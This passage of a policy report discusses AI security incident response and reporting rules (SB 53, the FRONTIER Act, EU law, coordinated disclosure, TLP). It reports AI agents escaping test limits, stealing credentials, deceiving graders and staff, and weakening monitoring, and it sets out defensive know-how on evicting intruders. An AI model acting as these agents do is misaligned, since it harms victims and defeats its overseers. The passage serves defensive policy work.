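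Watching an intruder for longer can make responders more likely to find every way in. If an intruder has five ways in and responders have an independent 90% chance of finding each, their chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If another day of watching raises the chance for each to 98%, the chance of finding all five rises to about 90%. In practice, these chances are seldom independent and responders don't know how many routes there are, so they can't calculate when to stop watching.

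While defenders watch, the intruder still has access. The advisory dates from 2020, when its readers could reasonably expect the intruder to be human. NSA's *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) describes attackers using AI to speed up and widen their intrusions, and the agents inside Hugging Face averaged more than five actions a minute on their busiest day. An intruder that fast can do far more during a day of watching than a human could.

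The case for watching an intruder depends largely on whether responders can limit the harm in the meantime. The advisory suggests quietly reducing the privileges of the accounts the intruder is using. CISA's playbooks also allow responders to steer the intruder into a walled-off system, but only if the security team is experienced. If the intruder is stealing weights, responders can use a cruder method and slow the connection, because the file is so large. The 1.5 terabytes the intruder still lacks would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to copy out at 1 gigabit a second, but almost two weeks at 10 megabits a second. The lab sets the lower limit at a gateway it runs, so the provider need not know. At that speed, each day of watching risks losing about another 5% of the weights. The slowdown might make the intruder suspicious, though networks often slow down for ordinary reasons.

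If the lab could not restrict the transfer, or if an agent is actively attacking someone, the lab should cut the connection at once and accept that it may have missed a way in. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, summarises the October practices as collecting evidence and "then" shutting down the activity. That order is sensible for an agent that has already stopped or can do little more harm. But the practices also include building ways to terminate agents quickly, which would be of little use if a lab had to finish its forensic copies first. Saul (2026), in slides for the NIST workshop, recommends making such choices in advance by working out what a firm can isolate without breaking its service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

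The group watches from 14:00 on Monday to 14:00 on Tuesday, finds a fourth way in (an access key that can create new accounts), and then closes all four at the same time. CISA advises coordinating with service providers and law enforcement before removal begins, which is awkward when a service provider is under suspicion. The head of security therefore asks the provider to have a team on standby all afternoon and tells it the exact time only five minutes beforehand.

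### Changing credentials in a safe order

New passwords are useless if the intruder can read them as people set them. If a lab puts a new key into a secrets store that the intruder can still open, it has handed the key over. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read came from a store like this, so replacing them safely would have meant securing the store first. A workable order is:

1. Prepare clean computers that have never joined the suspect network, and issue new credentials only from them, over the out-of-band channel.
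2. End all live sessions, because changing a password doesn't always log out someone who is already in.
3. Secure the systems that issue or store other credentials, such as the central login service and the secrets store.
4. Replace the administrators' credentials, then those that software uses, then those of ordinary staff.

The joint advisory recommends that responders cover every compromised account and device in one planned operation, so these steps should follow closely on one another. It also describes a problem with krbtgt, the account that Windows networks use to sign the digital tickets that admit users to other systems. The network keeps this account's previous password as well as the current one, so a ticket that an intruder forged with the old password can still work after a single change. Administrators therefore have to change the password twice, and let the first change reach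 every login server before making the second.

Credentials that belong to software are easy to overlook. Saul tells firms to list them before any incident: the roles that programs run under, their keys and service accounts, and the tokens that let one system act for another. A lab without this list will have to spend hours compiling it during the incident.

The invented lab has a list and still needs 20 hours. Administrators are working again by 16:00 on Tuesday and most staff by the evening, and the lab changes the last software keys at 10:00 on Wednesday. Several internal services stop for part of that time because somebody missed a key that the services depended on. The lab also withdraws the provider's support access, except for one named engineer supervised by lab staff. This doesn't entirely shut the provider out, because it owns the machines. A lab that distrusted the whole company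 would have to move its model elsewhere, which could take weeks.

### Readmitting a suspected member

Under the seventh October practice, labs should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Johnson adds that, under the guidance, executives should be involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, but only after someone has explained the risks to them. The same principles apply reasonably well to an organisation under suspicion. Someone outside that organisation should establish what happened, and a named person should then decide, in writing, whether it may return and how much it may see.

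The conditions for return depend on what was wrong. A member whose systems were breached can return once it has rebuilt the affected devices, replaced its credentials and exchanged new keys in person. A captured member can return only once it has disclosed its interest and accepted outside checks on its decisions, and it should probably be barred from some tasks permanently. In both cases it makes sense to start with a small task and review the arrangement after a few weeks. Members also need a realistic way to return, because firms that expect permanent exclusion will be slow to admit a breach.

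On Thursday the company that runs the group chat delivers its access records. They show that someone logged in as the provider's support engineer at 09:43 on Monday, three minutes after the head of security's message and nine minutes before the transfer stopped. The provider's door records show the engineer was in a server hall at the time, without a laptop or phone. The agency examines the engineer's laptop and finds a program that had been copying passwords for a month. The provider had been compromised, and nothing suggests that the engineer or anyone else there helped the intruder.

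The provider rebuilds the laptop and checks those of the engineer's colleagues. It rejoins the group nine days after the eviction, at first only to answer questions about its own traffic records. During those nine days, the lab has only one supervised engineer to work with, and nobody in the group can see whether the intruder has moved on to the provider's other customers. The forensic firm and the agency also have their own devices checked, since finding one leak does not rule out a second.

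## The case for reporting at once to one government authority

By 16 July 2026, Hugging Face knew that an intruder had taken credentials from its servers. By then, working Hugging Face credentials had been on a message board inside OpenAI for five days, and nobody outside the two companies could see both facts. Supporters of a single government authority want every serious AI incident reported to it immediately, because they think only a state can reliably connect such facts.

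There is a good case for reporting to one government authority, because a state can require reports from labs and victims alike and notice what the reports have in common. A lab can read its own agents' logs and a victim can search its own servers, but competitors seldom show each other either. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic revealed in October that its agents had tried to get visas through the State Department's site, submitted a false tip about a killing in Philadelphia and avoided paying for data on a Georgia state website. Officials in three places might each have noticed one odd submission. If they had all reported these to the same office, someone there could have started looking for a common source before Anthropic's announcement.

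A state can also compare a report with secret intelligence. In the invented case of the stolen weights, only the agency in the group could check the unfamiliar address against what it knew about foreign intruders. And a state can compel companies to answer. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on their recent security incidents.

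The argument for a single recipient is mostly about responsibility. If a lab sends the same report to five offices, each can reasonably assume that another is handling it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a report takes effort to produce and brings society little benefit if it sits in a state agency with little authority. They expect the federal government to lead whenever national security is at stake, because individual states often lack the money, expertise and political standing to do so.

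### A proposal for a national security incident regime

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) designed a reporting system of this kind for the US. The system covers only the most serious threats, such as attacks on power grids, engineered diseases and loss of control over an AI system. Ortega took most of its parts from US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research.

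In the first phase, preparation, the developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). This is a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, made up of specific claims with evidence for each. For example, the developer might claim that the model can't meaningfully help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and cite a trial in which novices did no better with the model than without it. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. If the developer finds that the model is helping someone attack an electricity substation, it has to report this whether or not the attack succeeds.

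Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. The staff on call may not know enough about, say, water treatment to judge what is plausible. Checking an event against a written list of claims should be quicker.

In the second phase, rapid response, the developer notifies a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The developer can call a 24-hour hotline or send a short form describing what led up to the incident, its effects and the steps taken so far. The agency coordinates containment if necessary. After a blackout, for example, it would bring together the grid companies and other parts of government. Other industries have similar deadlines. Nuclear plants must report within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and aircraft operators must notify accident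 investigators at once.

The third phase is hardening defences. Once the danger has passed, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the developer's documents and the model itself. It can then require every relevant developer to change its security, including those that had no incident. The US nuclear regulator used comparable powers after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, when it began keeping at least two inspectors at every plant.

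The definition is the most useful part of the proposal because it addresses what went wrong at OpenAI, where one team saw agents reach the internet in late May and nobody treated it as an incident. A written claim that test agents cannot reach the internet would have given that team a definite standard to compare with what it saw. Under a 24-hour rule, the notice would have been due around 27 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

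As written, though, the regime covers only publicly released models, so it would not have covered an unreleased model under test. Ortega notes that it could in principle extend to models that developers use internally, and after what happened in July, a version that leaves those out seems to have little point. The regime would also give developers a reason to make as few claims as possible, since they might have to report on each one. Ortega tentatively suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

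The comparison with other industries is weaker here because an AI agent, or a person directing it, might read the lab's message to the regulator, which isn't a risk with a damaged reactor. That makes a form sent by email a poor choice for the first notice. Ortega also cites the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. It could do so because it already directed air traffic, but no agency has that kind of control over AI labs' computers.

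### What existing laws require

The laws passed so far are narrower than Ortega's proposal, and most require slower reporting. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophic harm of listed kinds, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, an authority such as the police | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government |
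| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | The same definition | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Modelled on California's |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Recipients must protect trade secrets and security information |

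Illinois has a third state law, SB 315, which uses the same definition as the other two. A lab whose incident met every definition would therefore report to several governments on different timetables, and none of these laws names a US federal agency as the main recipient. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European authorities share what they receive with other countries under confidentiality agreements, so the US government might learn of an American lab's incident from the EU.

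Fifteen days is a long time in an AI incident. The entire July incident lasted ten days, from when the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's public admission.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the July intrusion

In the weeks after the intrusion, Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the three state laws. Those laws list four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage, and the intrusion caused no such harm. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, has three conditions, and an incident must meet all of them.

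The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This was arguable. The agents got round their restrictions, but they may have just been using every available means to finish the task. OpenAI's later review of cheating doesn't settle the question, because a lawyer could dispute whether the automated graders that the models tried to deceive count as controls.

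The second condition is that the deception happened outside a test designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the incident probably met it, since ExploitGym tested hacking ability and wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company. The third condition, that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", was the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of 50 deaths.

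An incident that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October comes closer. Lau and colleagues quote the Financial Times as reporting that the company's agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring systems during internal coding work. That seems to meet the first two conditions fairly clearly, but the third is open to dispute, so a company's lawyers could still find a reason not to report.

Arnold and Llerena object that this design requires a developer to know what an incident demonstrates before it has to report it, when the purpose of reporting is to find that out. They would require developers to report anything unexpected, any sign of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and any serious safety or security failure, whether or not it caused harm. These rules would also cover unreleased models. Even when current laws apply, they require little more than the date and a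 brief summary. A valid report to California in July could have left out the message board that OpenAI's staff had seen in May and that the company voluntarily disclosed in August.

Arnold and Llerena are less insistent on speed than Ortega. They think reports of many incidents, including this one, can wait so that the company can concentrate on the response. Where a fast report would get in the way, they suggest sending a simple notice first and the details later. The events of July support the second suggestion better than the first. OpenAI's staff wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, two days before its agents took over a research cluster. A bare notice to an authority that also had Hugging Face's report might have prompted somebody to compare the two in time. A full report would have been impossible that week because OpenAI did not yet know what had happened.

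### The FRONTIER Act

The main attempt to create a single federal recipient is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set up an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Its incident definition also has four parts, but a company would have to report any one of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident
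- loss of control of the model
- deception of the developer, with the same conditions as in the state laws

The first and third require no injury. The developer would have 72 hours to report after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The report would have to give the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, plus anything the Under Secretary adds by regulation. Each violation could cost the developer up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation.

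The bill doesn't define "loss of control", and the July case shows how much the reporting deadline depends on the definition. On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using an internal server to get further into the network. If that was enough for a reasonable belief, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, eleven days before the agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. If the reporting period began only when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in on 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the connection public.

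Hugging Face would have had no duty to report, because the duty falls on the model's developer. It could have reported voluntarily, since the bill opens the reporting system to the public. But the Under Secretary must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. These priorities are backwards for at least one kind of incident, since in July the victim published a warning before the developer understood its own part in the attack.

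The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A very capable model trained efficiently enough to stay below that threshold would create no duty to report. The bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold by regulation, but not lower it.

At the start of November, the FRONTIER Act was still only a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of its aims is to replace the patchwork of state rules on incident reporting. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill, and wanted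 to add rules on containing models in response to the Hugging Face intrusion. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

Anthropic had meanwhile circulated a rival draft that would have outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department assess frontier models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Having evaluators report makes sense if the developer is compromised, but the draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53. Safety advocates criticised it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic promised to revise parts of it.

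Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one, when Democrats will control both chambers. An NBC exit poll found that AI and data centres had weighed heavily with more than half of voters, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows what form legislation will take. Some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, which suggests that it would be hard to agree on one authority.

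### Whom a US lab could call in December 2026

Without a law, the federal government has built several bodies that each do part of the job.

The first, GOLD EAGLE, grew out of an executive order of 2 June. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report from 15 July, describes a coordination group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software flaws and avoid duplicating work. President Trump had told the Treasury, the National Cyber Director's office, the Defense Department and NSA to set it up. CISA also takes part, according to the White House (2026), which describes GOLD EAGLE as a clearinghouse that has already begun collecting and ranking flaws. The announcement is full of praise for the project but doesn't give figures for the flaws received or fixed.

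GOLD EAGLE deals with software flaws, so it would have been a natural place to send the Artifactory flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog on 6 July. But its description does not cover an agent that leaves notes for other agents or ignores the limits of a test.

The second body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Its stated job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be about the start of February 2027. Putting the intelligence chief in charge at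 least gives the task force access to secret information, one of the main advantages a state is supposed to have.

CISA is missing from the White House AI task force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted this the day after the announcement, and four weeks later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), published in May, had already quoted an industry source who thought that staff cuts and doubts about CISA's future had made it harder for companies to know with whom to share threat intelligence. A single reporting authority is meant to solve that problem, though the complaint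 comes from one anonymous source. CISA still has a role in AI policy, since it helped to write the October practices.

Under a third arrangement, companies don't report to any government body. In the accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, the companies committed to internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Lau and colleagues say the accord reflects a White House preference for self-policing over regulation.

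Voluntary sharing also creates legal uncertainty. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they pass technical signs of an attack to the government or to each other. Congress let the act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, so a lab's lawyers have to check whether it is in force on the day of the incident. They would also have to decide whether an agent's written reasoning counts as a sign of an attack, which is doubtful when the agent is the company's own.

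So a lab with an emergency might call the FBI, CISA, NSA or the task force, and could defend any of those choices. Presidents have tried to fix this. George W. Bush put one person in the White House in charge of coordinating cyber policy, but according to Lawfare, early efforts like this did not produce a lasting coordinator.

Designating an authority to receive reports would be easier than ensuring it could act on them. The Frontier Model Forum rightly notes that a reporting requirement doesn't create that capacity. Suppose a single authority had received Hugging Face's account on 16 July. A duty officer would have had to suspect that a lab's own test was responsible, call the few companies with models that capable, and ask whether any of them had been running hacking tests the previous weekend. OpenAI would then have had to search its message board. This might have taken a day for someone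 who knew what to ask. An office without such a person would have filed the report without acting on it. Even if the government had the power to stop a model, it couldn't have used that power until someone identified which model to stop.

### A hub that leaks or buries reports

The main objection is that a single authority is a single point of failure. Government agencies suffer breaches too, and an intruder inside this one could read every lab's incident reports, learn which break-ins the victims had noticed, and see which flaws they hadn't yet repaired. Political leaders could also pressure the authority to ignore inconvenient reports or use them against companies they dislike, and nobody else would know if the law allowed only one recipient.

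There are reasons to take political steering seriously in the US. *America Exposed* (2025), by the advocacy group Issue One, argues that politicisation is crippling American cyber defence. Its examples include the weakening of CISA and the removal of General Timothy Haugh as head of NSA. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. An official serving under him might well hesitate to escalate a report suggesting that the industry should be restrained.

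Steering could also work in the other direction. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so a lab that confides in the task force is confiding in the head of an agency that is investigating it. In October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic, which is also in court over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply chain risk, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The company has an interest in saying so, but its lawyers would presumably advise it to report only what the law requires. This suggests that labs would hold back information, though it doesn't show that any official has buried or misused an AI incident report.

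Supporters of a hub can reply that the first message could contain less. A minimal notice might give only the time, whether the incident is continuing, and a name and number to call back. An intruder who read it would learn that someone had noticed something, but not what. However, the hub couldn't match such notices to each other, because they would omit details like the particular stolen credentials that linked OpenAI and Hugging Face.

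Hashes offer a partial way round this. Each company could send the hub hashes of the credentials involved in its incident. Identical credentials produce identical hashes, so the hub could spot a match without learning the credentials. Hugging Face could have done this as soon as it had its list, and OpenAI could have done it for everything on the message board. The method works only for long random strings. There are only about 4.3 billion possible internet addresses of the older type, so an ordinary computer could quickly hash them all and find out which one a company had sent.

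The lab could also deposit the full report in encrypted form. The hub would store a file it cannot open, and other bodies would hold the key. Standard methods can split the key into three parts so that any two open the file and one alone reveals nothing. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an intruder gets at least two parts is about 0.7%. If each holder independently has a 90% chance of being reachable at night, responders can open the file about 97% of the time, so the split improves on a single key-holder in both respects. The risks would be higher if all three holders used the same email provider. A dated deposit also makes it harder for an official to pretend that no report arrived. But the file can't help anyone contain an incident until somebody opens it, so the deposit is more useful as a record than as a way to speed the response.

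A simpler remedy for burial is to send the report to a second office. Suppose each office independently has a 5% chance of leaking the report and a 5% chance of burying it. Sending it to both raises the chance of a leak to nearly 10% but cuts the chance that both bury it to 0.25%. Adding recipients therefore protects against a captured hub, which may bury reports, but increases the risk of leaks if a hub has been penetrated.

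The FRONTIER Act already contains a version of this. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports, and could then sue a developer that broke the rules. Many attorneys general are not from the president's party, including newly elected Democrats in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, so they are unlikely to bury a report to protect the White House, though some might publicise one to embarrass it. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to send Congress an anonymised annual summary of reviewed incidents, starting by January 2028. A lab could notice if the summary left out an incident it had reported, though possibly a year too late to help.

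The bill sets no limit on how many attorneys general may opt in. If all 50 did, each with the same 5% risk, the chance of at least one leak would be about 92%. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know and allows rules for sending them securely to the states, but secure transmission doesn't protect a report after it arrives. Using only one or two state offices, chosen in advance, would provide most of the protection against a report being buried and expose far less. Those offices could receive the minimal notice at the same time as the hub, and the details only if the hub failed to respond within, say, a day.

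## The case for a small vetted circle

Sending an incident report to more offices makes it harder to suppress but easier to leak. Supporters of a small vetted circle worry more about leaks. They would first give the details to a group of people who can fix the problem and have vetted one another beforehand, then tell everyone else once there is something for them to do.

Most people can do little with early details of an incident. Suppose a lab discovers that its agents have used an unknown flaw in a popular server program. The lab can halt its agents, and the program's maker can write a fix. A hospital that runs the program can do neither, and it may not be able to switch the program off while it waits. An attacker who reads the same details could use them the same day. Security researchers have largely accepted this reasoning. *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination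 and Disclosure* (2020), published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which about 92% followed a form of coordinated disclosure and only 4% published everything at once.

There may also be only a few people who can fix an AI incident. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can stop it without outside help. Ordinary software flaws can involve far more people. The coordination centre CERT/CC notified 1,643 vendors about the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a component of a great many programs, and was fairly sure it had missed some. An open-weight model is more like Log4j, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

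### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

The small circle takes its method from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling a newly found software flaw. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes it as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left to tell. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work into six steps:

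1. **Discovery.** A finder, often an outside researcher, discovers a flaw.
2. **Reporting.** The finder tells the vendor, the company that makes the product. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. **Validation and prioritisation.** The vendor or coordinator checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is.
4. **Remediation.** The vendor writes and tests a fix. The coordinator looks for other vendors with the same flaw and brings them in. All of them keep the matter secret under an embargo.
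5. **Publication.** The parties publish an advisory describing the flaw and the remedy.
6. **Deployment.** Users install the fix.

Coordinators tell vendors about a flaw in stages. According to CERT/CC's *Maintaining Pre-Disclosure Secrecy*, the company that must write the original fix usually hears first, because everyone else is waiting for that fix. Companies that only build the fix into their own products can hear later. Coordinators sometimes tell large service providers early, if the providers can shield their customers in advance or if the flaw threatens the systems that will distribute the fix. But telling one provider and not its competitor is hard to justify as fair.

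The parties should agree early on how long the embargo will last. FIRST sets no standard period, while Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, normally gives vendors 90 days. CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes for larger groups because each added party makes a leak more likely, though rushing can produce a faulty fix. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* advises everyone to be ready to end the embargo immediately if the news gets out, and to publish whatever advice they have.

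FIRST suggests that a sharing group could expel a member who breaks its trust, for example by leaking. CERT/CC recommends against punishing leakers, although members can still choose whom they work with next time. CERT/CC's approach seems better for a network that may be compromised, because members have to feel able to admit a breach.

### What changes when the flaw is in an AI system

FIRST recommends an embargo only when there is no clear evidence that the flaw is already public or being exploited. In an AI incident, somebody or something is usually already exploiting the flaw, so there is less reason to keep it secret. Responders still need to hide that they have noticed the intruder and when they plan to act, but only for hours or days. A 90-day embargo would have made no sense in July, when OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

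Coordinated disclosure also assumes a good deal of honesty. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* includes "presume benevolence" among its principles, on the grounds that a person who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well. This is sensible when a stranger offers information, because responders can investigate the report without telling the stranger what they find. It is less sensible when the stranger is asking for information.

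An AI flaw may also have no obvious vendor. CERT/CC once published a warning that attackers can fool any classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model in steps to reduce its errors. The inventors of gradient descent couldn't repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the developers who used it. A similar problem arises if several labs' training methods produce agents that ignore the limits of a test. The circle would then have to include all those labs, which are competitors.

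### What the Traffic Light Protocol can enforce

Members of a circle need a quick way to tell each other how widely they may share a message. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which SecurityWeek traces to a British government centre for infrastructure security in 1999. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines the current labels, in use since August 2022. The examples below are illustrative.

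| Label | Who may receive the information | Example in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals addressed, or those present at a meeting | The time for removing an intruder |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | Which of a lab's servers the intruder reached |
| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | An address that clients should block |
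| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels | A description of how the agents behaved |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice on installing a fix |

Recipients need the sender's explicit permission to share more widely, and the sender may add further restrictions. The difference between the two AMBER labels is easy to miss. If a lab sends an AMBER report to its forensic firm, the firm may pass it to any client who needs it for protection, possibly including a rival lab.

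A TLP label can't enforce its own sharing limit. FIRST's standard contains no rules on encryption or storage, and its labels are not meant to affect freedom of information laws. An intruder in a recipient's mailbox can read a RED message as easily as any other, and the label would not excuse a company from handing the message over under subpoena. The label does make the limit clear to honest recipients, and it keeps anyone who ignores the limit from plausibly claiming to have misunderstood.

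FIRST designed TLP mainly for sharing between people and left its use in automated exchanges to whoever builds them. If a recipient's AI assistant summarises incoming mail, it will process a RED message before the recipient opens it, and the standard has no rule on whether that counts as disclosure. Until there is one, a sender can forbid recipients to put the message through any AI tool, since TLP allows senders to add restrictions.

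### Sharing among AI companies

The closest thing to a vetted circle for AI is an agreement that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the exchange as voluntary and restricted to member firms. It covers three categories of information:

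- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as skill at hacking, help with making weapons, or an ability to operate autonomously.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all restricted to safety and security, including improving safeguards and tests and detecting attacks. A company that learns of a rival's training problem may use the warning to check its own models but not to improve its products in general. The list includes incident response, but only for improving plans in advance. The published terms set out no procedure to follow during an incident, such as who calls whom or who may warn a victim outside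 the group.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this information had helped members improve their defences. The update gives no figures and names no incident, so outsiders have little basis for judging that claim. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member AI companies.

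The Frontier Model Forum has also experimented with graded access. It arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme for the results of biological safety tests, with one tier for the public, one for trusted experts and one that stays private. A lab could decide before an incident which kinds of facts belong in each tier, which would avoid arguments over each message later.

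The US government tried a somewhat wider circle. In January 2025 CISA published the JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, named after the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other agencies. The playbook explains what partners can voluntarily share about attacks on AI systems and flaws in them, and what CISA may do with that information. TLP labels control how it can be shared further. The playbook relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, whose protection is less certain now than when the playbook came out.

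### The 2024 proposal for reporting dangerous capabilities

A lab may learn that a model is dangerous before anything has gone wrong. After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted coordinated disclosure to that case in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. A dual-use capability is one that could do serious harm as well as good, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid.

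In their scheme, a finder, usually the developer or an evaluator, reports the capability to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends each to the "defenders" who can act on it. For a hacking capability, that might mean CISA, which would verify the result while the developer tightened security around the model. Agencies could then use the same model to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure before an adversary built something similar. The coordinator would need technical expertise, good relationships with both sides, independence from any one party and very strong security. O'Brien and colleagues thought it should collect only the information needed to route a report. They estimated that an office of 15 people could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million.

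They saw that a public health agency could take charge of a biological threat, but no agency had clear responsibility for a model that acts autonomously or deceives people. They suggested that the coordinator track such risks itself, and expected the developer to lead the response to a loss of control. The events of July 2026 count against relying on the developer to lead that response, because OpenAI had the best access to its agents and still needed another company's evidence to realise what the agents had done.

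Congress didn't create the coordinator. The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute, which O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund, got a new name and a different emphasis that June. GOLD EAGLE now does part of the coordinator's job for software flaws, and the FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce official a similar role for incidents, but neither is an early warning system for capabilities.

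### When a European CSIRT may hold a report back

The European Union (2024) included a version of the small circle in its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The report goes through a single platform to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The CSIRT then normally forwards it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) points out that this creates a constantly updated register of dangerous flaws that often have no fix, which would be extremely valuable to an intruder.

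Article 16 therefore allows the first CSIRT to delay forwarding a report in exceptional circumstances, on justified cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. The CSIRT must inform ENISA immediately, give its reasons and say when it will forward the report.

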